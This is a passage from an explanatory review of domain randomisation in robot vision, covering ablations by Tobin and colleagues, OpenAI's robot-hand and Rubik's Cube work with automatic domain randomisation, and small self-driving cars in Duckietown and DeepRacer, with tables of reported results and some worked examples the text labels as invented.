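The team then ran ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when those images shared fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so at this scale new colours helped more than new object positions. But each set of textures also came with its own lighting, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from random colours and how much from random lights.

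Further ablations used 20,000 training images. The table gives the average error on real photographs in centimetres.

| Training | Target alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving distractors out of the training images had almost no effect on the error when the target stood alone, but quadrupled it when other objects were present. If the target is the only thing on the table in every training image, a network can find it by detecting anything that isn't table. Randomising colours doesn't prevent this, because the rule works with any colour.

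With enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one first trained on real photographs. Tobin and colleagues had expected this earlier training to be necessary, but it helped mainly when there were few simulated images.

Rendering quality did matter in a later study, *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020), which used almost the same network to estimate the position and orientation of simple objects. Alghonaim and Johns rendered 30,000 training images per object at each of eight quality levels and tested on 100 real photographs per object. Without directional lights, the sideways error averaged 4.37 cm. Switching these lights on cut it to 1.44 cm, and better shadows, smoother edges and a more advanced renderer reduced it to 0.53 cm.

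The lights probably made such a difference because without them all the visible faces of a cube have nearly the same shade, and the edges between them disappear. Random colours can't replace that missing shading. In this test, the approximate colours of the object and its background were known in advance. But with unfamiliar, cluttered backgrounds, Alghonaim and Johns found that random textures and distractors were both important, in line with the 2017 results.

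### The average that training minimises

Domain randomisation can be written as one objective:

min_θ E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} E_{x ~ p(x | ξ)} [ loss(f_θ(x), y) ]

The symbol ξ (xi) stands for one complete set of random choices, including the colours, lamps and camera. The distribution p(ξ) describes how often each set comes up, and the designer fixes it by choosing the ranges. Given ξ, the simulator places the object and renders an image x. The object's true position is y, and f_θ is the network with adjustable weights θ. The loss measures how far the estimate f_θ(x) is from y. Each E means an average, first over the images that one set of choices can produce and then over all the sets. Training adjusts θ to minimise the overall average loss.

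Suppose a network could find a cone either by its red colour, with an error of 0.5 cm, or by its outline, with an error of 1 cm. If the cone is always red and nothing else is, the squared errors are 0.25 and 1, so training favours colour. If the simulator instead colours everything at random, looking for red picks the wrong object nine times out of ten and misses by 20 cm. The average squared error of the colour rule then rises to about 360, while the outline rule's stays at 1.

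This objective does not include the real world. The hope is that the real room lies inside the simulated range, so that a network that does well across the range also does well in the room. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that if the random settings cover those of the target environment, the policy will be able to perform there.

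Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because a detector can have a low average error and still have a large error in a rare kind of scene. If the average error over all simulated scenes is c, and scenes like the real room make up a share q of them, the average error in those scenes can be as high as c/q. With an overall average of 0.4 cm, that limit is 0.8 cm if half of the simulated scenes resemble the real room, but 40 cm if only 1% do. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the real room, but it also makes scenes like that room a smaller share of the training.

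In practice that share is tiny. If a training scene counts as similar only when six separate settings, such as the strength and direction of the lamp, each fall within the right tenth of their range, only one scene in a million qualifies. Tobin and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands, so their training set probably contained no scene much like the real table. The detector presumably worked because it had learned to ignore colour and lighting, and therefore didn't need examples that matched the table's colour.

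Training on simulators that closely match reality does not guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulation, constructs an example in which every simulator can be made arbitrarily close to reality. Training still selects the more rewarding of two actions, which breaks a safety limit in the real environment.

### The right answer must not depend on the random choices

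A network can learn to ignore colour only if the right answer doesn't depend on it. Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021) make this condition explicit in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* by dividing a scene's properties into relevant and irrelevant ones and requiring that the right answer not depend on the irrelevant ones.

They also prove that, under this condition, ignoring the irrelevant properties doesn't increase the average loss. Suppose the network adds a quantity computed from the object's position to one computed from the lamp. Some lamp gives the lowest average loss. If the lamp quantity is fixed at its value under that lamp, the network behaves under every lamp as it did under the best one. The right answer doesn't depend on the lamp, so the network's average loss can't have risen.

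The proof's weak point is its assumption that the network can compute the two quantities separately, which Rabinovitz and colleagues call idealistic. Each pixel's colour depends on both the lamp and the surface, and an image of a plain scene may not contain enough information to separate them. The proof also shows only that a network unaffected by the lamp can be among the best, not that training will find one.

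The condition fails in their experiments with contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels by picking out, from many images, the one that shows a later moment of the same video. If each simulated video has its own random textures, the network can find the right image by matching the wallpaper. It then learns to rely on the background, as it would if each task had its own tablecloth.

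The remedy was to render the later image with different textures, so that only the objects' positions still matched. Rabinovitz and colleagues tested both versions on a real arm that pushed a cube towards a position shown in a picture. When the picture was a photograph of the real scene, the cube ended up an average of 15.3 cm from the goal with ordinary randomisation and 7.6 cm with the changed textures.

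Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, give a similar rule for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They argue that the random changes need not be realistic, but must vary what varies in reality and leave the reward and the physics unchanged. If a robot earns its reward by reaching a red target, recolouring the target makes the image inconsistent with the reward. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) puts the rule in causal terms, saying that the changes should alter only features that are not effects of the answer the model must predict.

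Part of Mozifian and colleagues' theory assumes that the reward is a linear function of the scene's underlying variables, with Gaussian noise, and that training varies each of these variables. Few camera-guided tasks are this simple. The researchers also had a real arm reach for a target ten times with each method. Two versions of their method, which explicitly trains the network to treat differently coloured scenes alike, succeeded 8 and 7 times. A standard method trained on random scenes without that objective succeeded 5 times. With only ten attempts per method, these differences could easily be due to chance.

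Tobin and colleagues' detector met the condition because it had to find a shape, whatever its colour. For the same reason, it could not have sorted objects by colour. Suppose the task is to find the red cone in a pair, but the simulator repaints both cones at random after recording the red one's position. The network then cannot tell which cone is the target, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between them, on bare table.

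Some tasks in *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (Garcia, Strudel and colleagues, 2023) named colours, such as stacking a red cube on a green one. The researchers therefore gave random textures to the table, walls, floor and robot, but only slightly shifted the hue, saturation and brightness of the objects. The shifts had to be large enough to cover the difference between simulated and real colours, but small enough that one cube could not be mistaken for another. Pure red and pure yellow are 60 degrees apart on the usual colour circle, so shifting each by up to 30 degrees in either direction could make them the same hue. Policies trained without any randomisation never succeeded on the real robot, while those trained with it succeeded in 93% of attempts on average across seven tasks.

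### What the theory covers

Theorists have proved that domain randomisation can work, but for problems quite unlike learning from images. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse how far a policy trained on random simulators falls short of the best possible policy for the real system. For a finite set of simulators, they show that this shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over a long task, that is much smaller than the worst possible shortfall, which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

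They assume that one of the simulators matches the real system exactly, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time, which rules out irreversible events such as breaking a cup. They also assume that the robot observes the full state directly, whereas a camera gives it only pixels. In their examples, the unknowns are physical quantities such as friction and wind. The policy also needs a memory to work out, from the effects of its movements, which simulator it seems to be in. The 2017 detector has no memory and sees only one frame.

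When the possible settings are continuous, Chen and colleagues instead require a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to reality. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that real applications rarely meet this requirement. Their result allows incomplete and noisy observations, but it concerns training against the worst simulator in the set rather than the average one. It also applies only to linear systems, in which an observation is a fixed linear function of the hidden state plus noise. Camera images don't fit this description, because when a block slides across a table, some pixels switch abruptly from the table's colour to the block's.

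A more recent approach fits the random ranges to recordings from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that with enough recordings the fitted settings approach the true ones. They too assume that the simulators include the real system and that the robot observes its full state. They also require that only the true settings can explain the recordings. Estimating lamps and surface colours this way would break this requirement in a plain scene, because different pairs of lamp and surface can produce the same image. So the evidence for domain randomisation in vision still comes from experiments.

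### Changes that nobody included

The designer also has to anticipate the kinds of change that will occur. Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew through an opening in a wall and then crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor. The simulator had contained no such door. More wall colours would hardly have helped, because the reflection looked like open space.

Automatic methods, such as the one OpenAI later used for a robot hand, can widen a range without human tuning, but someone still has to choose which properties the simulator varies. Photorealistic materials do not remove this need, because a robot trained in a simulator with perfect wood grain but no mirrors would still be unprepared for mirrors.

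### Adding real images

Designers can also train on real images after the random ones, which adds details they did not think to simulate. Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tested this on car detection in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. They covered 36 car models in random photographs and rendered them against random background photographs, with up to twelve point lights and with floating shapes as distractors. They tested the detectors on 500 images from KITTI, a collection of real street scenes. The score was average precision, which is 100 for a detector that finds every car without false alarms.

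The best detector scored 78.1 when trained on 100,000 of these images and 79.7 when trained on Virtual KITTI, a set of 2,500 realistic images that imitates the streets in the test. Two other types of detector scored about 7 and 10 points higher with the random images than with the realistic ones. The comparison is not quite even, since the random set was 40 times as large, though its images took almost no effort to make.

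Real images made a much bigger difference. Training on 6,000 KITTI images alone gave a score of about 96.4, some 18 points higher than training on the random images alone. Training on the random images first and then on the real ones raised the score to 98.5, which cut the gap to a perfect 100 by more than half. On their own, though, the random images were a poor substitute for real ones. Tremblay and colleagues suggest this was partly because their random scenes ignored context, such as the way parked cars line up along a street.

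Unlike the 2017 study, this one varied lights and textures separately. One version of the detector scored 73.7 with everything randomised. Fixing the light lowered the score to 67.6, leaving out random textures on the cars lowered it to 69.0, and removing the distractors lowered it by only 1.1 points. The distractors probably mattered less than in Tobin's tabletop scenes because the background photographs already contained a lot of clutter.

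The real training images and the test images came from the same collection, so the score of 98.5 applies to streets like those the detector had already seen. Real images from elsewhere may help far less. A detector trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes cars, scored 56.1 on KITTI, and further training on the random images raised its score to 83.7.

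## A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

Tobin and colleagues could give their objects any colour because their detector only had to find a shape. Turning a cube in a robot hand requires knowing which face is which, and shape alone isn't enough for that because a plain cube looks the same in 24 orientations. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI had a five-fingered robot hand turn a block with coloured faces to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block or got stuck. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave the same type of hand a Rubik's Cube and used an algorithm to set how widely the training scenes varied.

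### One network for seeing, another for moving

Both projects separated vision from control. A vision network takes one image from each of three cameras and outputs the object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, takes that pose and the fingertip positions and outputs changes to the joint angles about 12 times a second. The policy never receives an image, so unusual lighting can affect the finger movements only by causing a wrong pose estimate.

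The split also reduces the number of images that must be rendered. In 2018 the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice to cope with the random variation, but the vision network trained on images of just one million simulated moments, each rendered with a random appearance.

The policy has to tolerate errors in the pose, so the team added random noise to the poses during training. With cameras supplying the pose, the real hand reached a median of 11.5 target orientations in a row, compared with 3.5 for a policy trained without the noise. Each median comes from ten trials, with results as far apart as 1 and 46, so the medians are rough.

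For the Rubik's Cube, the policy also needs the angle of each face. The centre sticker of a face looks the same after a quarter turn, so a single picture cannot show how far the face has turned. Akkaya and colleagues solved this by cutting one corner off each centre sticker. In most experiments, though, they used a modified Giiker cube, whose built-in sensors measure the face angles and send them by Bluetooth. The network needed the colours to tell the six faces apart. It didn't have to read the scrambled pattern, because the measured trials started from a solved cube and followed a fixed list of turns.

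### Keeping the faces distinct

In 2018 the designers set every visual range by hand:

| Part of the scene | Random variation |
|---|---|
| Faces of the block | Hue ±1%, saturation ±15% and value ±15% around the measured colours |
| Robot hand | Any colour; gloss from 0 to 100% |
| Lamps | Four to six, anywhere above the scene, with random relative and total strength |
| Cameras | Position ±1.5 mm, rotation up to 3 degrees, field of view ±1 degree |
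| Finished image | Contrast from 50 to 150%, noise of ±10% on each pixel |

The simulated hand could be any colour because its colour has no bearing on the block's pose. The team measured the colours of the real block's faces and kept the simulated colours close to them. *ORRB* (Chociej, Welinder and Weng, 2019) describes the software that rendered the images. One of its modules assigns random colours and patterns, and another varies a material around calibrated values, with separate limits for hue, saturation and value.

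If the 1% refers to the whole colour circle, a face's hue shifts by at most 3.6 degrees either way. A red face and an orange one 30 degrees apart would stay at least 22.8 degrees apart. Saturation and value need wider ranges, because glare lowers saturation and a dim lamp lowers value, though neither changes the hue much.

The 2018 list varies the lamps' number, position and strength but not their colour, so it does little to prepare the network for a tinted lamp. The 2019 list adds colour temperature, tint and a hue shift for the whole image. The hue shift changes all the sticker colours together, roughly as a tinted lamp would, so red and orange stay about as far apart in hue as before. The network can still tell them apart by comparing several faces, but perhaps not from one sticker.

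### How the algorithm sets the ranges

Tuning the ranges for the 2018 policy by hand had taken months, and when Akkaya and colleagues ran that policy again on their updated robot setup, its average fell from 18.8 successes in a row to 4.0. They therefore developed automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which starts with little or no variation and adds more as the network improves. In the previous section's objective, ADR changes p(ξ), the distribution of scenes, while training adjusts θ.

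ADR works as follows:

1. Each property, such as the strength of the lamps, has its own range, and the simulator draws values evenly from it. For the vision network, all ranges start with zero width.
2. To test a range, the algorithm picks one property and one end of its range, and holds the property at that value. It draws all the other properties as usual and checks the network's answer on the resulting scene.
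3. It stores the result with earlier results for the same end. When it has enough of them, it takes their average and empties the store.
4. If the average reaches an upper threshold, that end of the range moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the end moves inwards. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Training continues on scenes drawn from the current ranges. The vision network's estimate counts as correct if the orientation is within 5 degrees, the position within 5 mm, and the face angles within similar limits. A range widens when at least 70% of the estimates at its edge are correct, and narrows when 30% or fewer are.

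Suppose the lamps' brightness currently ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal, the step is 0.1, and each decision uses 200 images. These values are invented, but the thresholds are real.

| Brightness held at | Correct answers | Decision | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 156 (78%) | Widen | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 104 (52%) | No change | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| 0.8, after more training | 144 (72%) | Widen | 0.7 to 1.3 |
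| 1.3, after the range of image noise has grown | 56 (28%) | Narrow | 0.7 to 1.2 |

The last row shows how the ranges affect each other, since the network could cope with bright lamps until the images also became noisier. The gap between the two thresholds stops small fluctuations in the score from repeatedly widening and narrowing a range. A range can widen only until the images no longer contain the information the network needs, for example because overexposure has turned every face white.

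Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall variety as

(1/d) Σ log(φ_H − φ_L)

where d is the number of properties, and φ_L and φ_H are the lower and upper ends of each range. The logarithm is natural, so an increase of 0.69 means that the typical width has doubled. While the vision network for the Rubik's Cube trained, this measure rose from −0.565 at an early checkpoint to 0.806 at the last one, which means the ranges became about four times as wide.

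### Pose errors on real images

In the 2018 project, the vision network's average error rose from 2.7 degrees and 3.1 mm on rendered images to 5.0 degrees and 9.3 mm on 992 real samples. Some of the difference probably comes from errors in the motion-capture system that supplied the true poses. Despite the larger errors on real images, the hand did almost as well with cameras as with motion capture, reaching a median of 11.5 orientations in a row compared with 13.

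The next table gives the errors for the Rubik's Cube. The two automatic rows are checkpoints from early and late in training.

| Training of the vision network | Orientation, simulated | Orientation, real | Position, real | Top face angle, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 4.0° | 128.8° | 69.4 mm | 85.3° |
| Ranges set by hand, 76 hours | 6.5° | 7.8° | 6.5 mm | 15.9° |
| Automatic ranges, 21 hours | 5.0° | 8.9° | 7.6 mm | 16.6° |
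| Automatic ranges, 75 hours | 15.8° | 7.5° | 6.2 mm | 13.8° |

Without randomisation, the network had the lowest orientation error in simulation but failed on real images. There, its orientation error was no better than the average of about 126.5 degrees expected from random guessing, and its error on the angle of the top face was barely better than the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Its position error was larger than the cube. The experiment removed all the visual variation at once, so it can't show how much of the failure came from colour or lighting.

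The automatic ranges improved on the hand-set ones only slightly. With about the same training time, they reduced the orientation and position errors by about 4% and the error in the top face angle by 13%. On the plain block, the orientation error fell from 5.2 to 5.1 degrees. Akkaya and colleagues point out that networks trained with wider ranges had lower errors on real images, but those networks had also trained for longer, which could explain much of the trend. The high simulated error in the last row is less of a concern, because the algorithm kept making the simulated scenes harder.

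Two other design choices mattered more. The network learns several outputs at once, and a weighting scheme gives more importance to those it still gets wrong. Removing this scheme raised the orientation error on real images from 7.8 to 19.1 degrees. The network also outputs each angle as one of a list of small intervals. Outputting a single number instead raised the top-face error from 15.9 to 35.3 degrees.

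### How much of the scramble the hand completed

For the physical test, the team used one standard scramble of 43 steps: 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same movements as solving it. The team ran ten trials of each policy.

| Training of the policy | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
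|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

A full scramble is close to the hardest case, and most cubes need fewer turns. Long sequences are hard because dropping the cube once ends the trial. If every step were equally difficult, a 20% success rate over 43 steps would mean the hand completed each step about 96% of the time. With only two successes in ten trials, however, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%.

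The policies in the first two rows were trained with the same amount of computing, so they give a fair comparison of the methods. The large improvement in the third row came with months of further training at a larger scale, so it can't be attributed to wider ranges alone. All the policies received the cube's pose from the cameras, and the ranges that differed between them were for physical properties such as friction and delays, so the first three rows show the benefit of ADR mainly for movement.

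When the cameras also had to supply the face angles, the best trial ended after 31 steps, and the hand never completed the full scramble. The cube's own sensors were off by about 6 degrees on average, while the most accurate vision network in the error table was off by about 14 degrees for the top face.

### What the cage supplied

Even in trials where ordinary cameras tracked the cube, the policy got the fingertip positions from a motion-capture system. It tracks small lights built into the fingers and, in the 2018 version, used 16 special cameras around the hand. The three ordinary cameras were fixed in the same cage, so the simulator needed to shift them by only 1.5 mm, whereas Tobin and colleagues had moved theirs within a box up to 10 cm wide. A network trained with such small shifts is probably of little use if someone moves a camera by a hand's breadth.

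The team also controlled what the cameras saw. In 2018 they found that a white background helped the vision network, and that it also helped to wipe the block between trials, because the hand left dirt on it. In 2019 they put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips each time, but the team did not measure its success rate.

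The results show that a network trained on simulated images can work on real ones inside a controlled cage. None of the published tests deliberately changed the lighting, so they don't show how much accuracy the network would lose under different lamps.

### What the designer still has to choose

Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that ADR cannot randomise an effect missing from the simulator, so the designer still has to list the properties that vary. To make up for missing physics, they disturbed the hand's movements and pushed the cube using a network with random weights. This doesn't help with missing visual effects, such as the glass door that Sadeghi and Levine's drone crashed into.

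The designer also decides how much a step changes each property. In the policy's training, one step changed the sliding friction by about 2% but the size of the cube by only 0.3%. The algorithm has no information about real rooms, so it may widen the range of a harmless property far beyond anything a robot will meet, yet stop early on one that varies a lot in practice.

A range can also keep growing after it starts to make colours ambiguous. Suppose red and orange stickers are 30 degrees apart in hue, and the simulator shifts each one independently by up to 20 degrees in either direction. The red sticker will then look more orange than the orange one in about 3% of scenes. The network may get some of these scenes wrong, but the range can still widen as long as 70% of all answers are correct. If a robot must never confuse these two colours, the designer has to limit the hue shift or test that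 pair separately.

Combinations of extremes are another weak point. The algorithm tests only one property at a time at the edge of its range, and random draws seldom produce several extremes at once. A network could therefore pass separate tests for dim light, strong tint and heavy noise but fail when all three occur together.

### Later robot hands

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) removed the cage and the motion capture. It used a cheaper four-fingered hand, three ordinary colour cameras and a cube with coloured, lettered stickers. The letters help the network identify a face when the colours are misleading. The vision network finds the cube's eight corners in each image, and the system then uses standard geometry to calculate the cube's pose from those corners and the known camera positions. Researchers can therefore move the cameras, as long as they measure the new positions.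 The camera positions in the five million training images were spread around the hand in a shell 30 cm thick.

Handa and colleagues used ADR for the policy but returned to setting the visual ranges by hand, which makes sense given how little ADR had improved vision in 2019. On three different days, their best policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 orientations in a row. A policy with hand-set physical ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. The team did not control the lighting, which may have differed between the days. On the real robot, they also found hand positions in which the pose estimates were unreliable, partly because the training images had too little variety in lighting. They recreated these positions in the simulator and rendered them under many more lights.

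*End-to-end RL Improves Dexterous Grasping Policies* (2025) describes a grasping system that uses ADR only for physical properties. The designers set both the starting and final ranges, so the algorithm controls only how quickly the variation grows. The team first trained a policy on depth images, which take less computation to render than realistic colour images, and then trained a second policy to copy it using two colour cameras. *DexMani* (2026), which describes a hand that rotates objects using vision and touch, still randomises appearance. Its simulator changes the object's colour and the direction of the light in each new attempt, and the brightness and contrast in every frame.

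The newest cube solvers largely avoid the problem of colour. In *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), cameras track coded markers on the cube, and the policy receives no colour information. The policy learned from recordings of a person operating the hand, not from randomised simulations. *FINGR* reports that a single hand solved all ten scrambled cubes it was given, in an average of 137 seconds, and completed 99% of 300 separate turns. The cube was the simpler 2×2×2 type, and the hand could put it down on a table to change its grip.

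In *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot solves a cube 40 cm wide. A camera reads the stickers between movements, but the movements rely on depth, so training them doesn't require simulated colour.

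## Small self-driving cars on changed floors

A depth camera can't find a painted lane line because the line is flat, so a car that follows the line has to tell it apart from the floor by colour or brightness. A new floor changes most of the image as well as the contrast that makes the line visible.

Two teaching platforms make it inexpensive to study how self-driving cars perform on changed floors. In Duckietown, small robots called Duckiebots drive on standard road tiles with a yellow centre line and white outer lines. The Duckiebots in these experiments steered by a single camera, whereas full-size road vehicles often add radar or lidar. DeepRacer, from Amazon Web Services, is a 1/18-scale car that drives between white lines. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks with only a few layers, so they are not a guide to how today's large pretrained models perform.

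*Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) mapped how much each part of the image influenced a Duckietown network's steering, and found that the lane markings had a strong influence. A network like this will probably steer badly if a new floor hides the markings or contains something that resembles them.

### Keeping only the yellow and the white

Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020) removed most of the floor's colour before the image reached the network in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*. Their software shrank each camera image, for example from 640 × 480 to 80 × 60 pixels, and cut off the part above the horizon. It then picked out yellow and white pixels by their colour values and put them in two separate channels. The floor disappears from the resulting image unless its colour is close to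 that of a line. The network received the last five images together, which steadied its steering. It then chose between left, right and straight ahead.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then started the car from 50 random positions on each test track. It completed a lap in 76%, 98% and 82% of attempts on three simulated tracks, and in 48 of 50 attempts on a real track with the same layout as the first. The team also changed the number and position of the lamps in the room and reports no effect, but gives no figures. The team credits domain randomisation for the successful transfer but doesn't list what the simulator varied, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the randomisation rather than from picking out the lines.

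There is also some reason to doubt that the lamps made no difference. A year later, *Real-world Deep Reinforcement Learning via Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Almási, 2021) described a new method as "much more robust to varying environmental conditions" than the old one. It also listed the new method's lack of fine-tuning on the real car as an improvement, which implies that the 2020 version needed it.

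### Varying the simulator instead

For this master's thesis, Almási gave the network ordinary colour images and no longer picked out the line colours. The simulator varied the car's size and speed, the camera's height, angle and field of view, the position of the light and the colour of the horizon.

On the real track, the best network completed a lap in 22 of 30 attempts, and one trained with a different learning algorithm did so in 16. A network trained without variation failed all 30, though it had succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts on a simulated copy of the track.

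This is strong evidence for randomisation in general but provides little evidence about floor colour. The thesis lists only two visual settings, the light and the horizon. The software cut off the top third of each image, where the horizon usually is, so the network saw little of the one colour that varied. Much of the benefit may have come from the physical settings, such as a field of view that ranged from 62.5 to 90 degrees. The simulator could have varied far more, since *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) mentions dozens of adjustable settings.

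The 2020 agent's 48 of 50 is not directly comparable with the later result of 22 of 30. The later test allowed 30 seconds for a lap instead of 45, and the earlier agent had apparently been adjusted on the real car.

### Mixing in real images

Béres (2021), at the same university, did vary the floor in *Domain Randomization for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Self-Driving Environments*. His simulator changed the colour and texture of the road tiles, the colour and position of the light, the sky, the camera and the surrounding objects. He also added real images to the training.

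Béres split the task between two networks, as OpenAI had done for its robot hand. The first, a variational autoencoder, compressed each image into eight numbers and learned by trying to rebuild the image from them. The second learned to steer from those numbers. An autoencoder needs no labels, so he could train it on raw video. He mixed 19,000 frames from three recordings of Duckiebots under varied lighting with an equal number of randomised images from the simulator.

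The next table shows how many times per 60 seconds of driving he had to put the real car back on the track, calculated from his average times between resets. The outer and inner figures are for the two directions of travel.

| Training images for the autoencoder | Room lights on (outer, inner) | Room lights off (outer, inner) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 12, 13 | not reported |
| Randomised simulation | 2, 0 | not reported |
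| Randomised simulation and real images | 0, 0 | 7, 11 |
| Ordinary and randomised versions of each scene, matched | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Randomisation made by far the largest difference. Adding real images removed the last two resets, but in two minutes of driving, a change that small could be due to chance. Béres also altered the colours and cropping of the images in the mixed set, so the real images may not explain all of the improvement.

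The method in the last row used no real images. It rendered each scene twice, once normally and once with random colours, and penalised the autoencoder when it produced different numbers for the two versions. With the room lights on, it did as well as the mixed method. With the room dark except for the car's own lamps, it needed 6 resets in total, while the mixed method needed 18. Perhaps training on real recordings from lit rooms made the mixed network rely more on normal light. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Randomization with Real Images for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, the later journal article on the mixed method, Béres and Gyires-Tóth (2023) report that it performed best of all the methods tested, but it did not in the thesis's test in the dark.

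The simulator results show that randomisation ranges can leave out ordinary conditions. The autoencoder trained only on randomised images kept the car on the road for an average of 83% of the allotted time in randomised scenes, but only 53% in the ordinary simulator. Béres noticed that the randomised images were usually much darker than the ordinary ones. With real images added to the training set, the averages were 88% and 74%.

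He had also noticed that an autoencoder trained on randomly coloured images must store the colour of the floor and sky to rebuild them, which wastes some of its eight numbers on details that don't matter for steering. So he had it rebuild the ordinary version of each scene instead. This method scored 91% in the randomised simulator, the highest of all 13 methods, but on the real track the car did not complete a single tile.

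Mixing simulated and real images also worked for marking out the lane in a picture. Duckietown's *Sim2Real Lane Segmentation via Domain Adaptation* (2025) summarises a 2020 study of four ways to adapt a simulator-trained network, in which this mixture tied for best. Histogram matching, which shifts an image's colours until their overall distribution resembles that of other images, didn't improve on training in simulation alone. It probably shares the weakness of simple white balance, since a new floor can cause it to shift the colours of the lines.

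### DeepRacer on carpet, on concrete and in sunlight

Balaji, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *DeepRacer*, discarded colour. Their network received one greyscale image of 160 × 120 pixels at a time and chose among ten combinations of steering and speed. They trained it in simulation and tested it on a replica of one simulated track, printed on carpet. The tests included two speeds, bright sunlight, and runs without the barriers that normally hid the surroundings. They also laid a 12-metre track of white duct tape in an office corridor, where it crossed carpet and concrete and exposed the camera to clutter and bright lights.

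To prepare the network for such changes, the researchers altered some of the training images. The colour alteration randomly changed hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with a probability of 0.2. The table shows how many of six trials succeeded in each condition. It has two baselines because the paper is unclear about whether the networks given altered images were trained on track B alone or on tracks B and D.

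| Training | Carpet, 0.5 m/s | Carpet, 1 m/s | Sunlight | No barriers | Tape track | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track B, images unaltered | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Tracks B and D, images unaltered | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Random colour | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 26 |
| Images shifted sideways | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Artificial shadows | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| All alterations together | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
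| Top speed of 2.33 m/s in training | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| Best combination of settings | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 27 |

Random colour was the best single image alteration and doubled the number of successes. It helped most in sunlight and without barriers. On the tape track, the only test with a different floor, it succeeded in three of six trials, the same as the unaltered network trained on track B. With six trials, the true success rate could be from about 12% to 88%. The tape track also had a different shape and background from the carpet track, so even a clear drop in success there would not have shown that the floor caused it.

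Training at a higher speed, which is unrelated to colour, produced almost as many successes as randomising colour did. Each row also describes a single trained network, and another training run with the same settings might have scored several points higher or lower. Balaji and colleagues conclude that their policies generalise to changes in lighting and in the track's colour and texture. The sunlight results support the claim about lighting, but four successes in six on the tape track are weak evidence for the claim about colour and texture.

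The network took greyscale images as input, so random changes of hue could affect it only by making parts of the image lighter or darker. The team didn't test a network with colour input, so the results don't show whether greyscale helped.

### How each remedy breaks

None of these studies compared the remedies on the same car and floor, but arithmetic can show where each one fails. Suppose the software counts a pixel as white if all three channels are above 0.8, and as yellow if red and green are above 0.6 and blue is below 0.5. The table applies these invented thresholds and the standard greyscale weights used earlier to a few surfaces.

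| Surface | Light | Pixel | Counted as | Grey value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White line | White | (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) | White | 0.90 |
| White line | Warm (1.0, 0.8, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.72, 0.45) | Yellow | 0.74 |
| White line | White, half as strong | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | Neither | 0.45 |
| Yellow line | White | (0.90, 0.70, 0.10) | Yellow | 0.70 |
| Pale grey floor | White | (0.70, 0.70, 0.70) | Neither | 0.70 |
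| Glossy dark floor reflecting a lamp | White | (1.00, 1.00, 1.00) | White | 1.00 |

Fixed thresholds fail when the light changes. Under the warm lamp, the software classifies the white outer line as the yellow centre line, so the car may steer towards the wrong side of the road. In dim light, the white line disappears from the processed image, and training cannot recover it. Good automatic white balance and exposure would prevent both errors, at least where one lamp lights the whole track.

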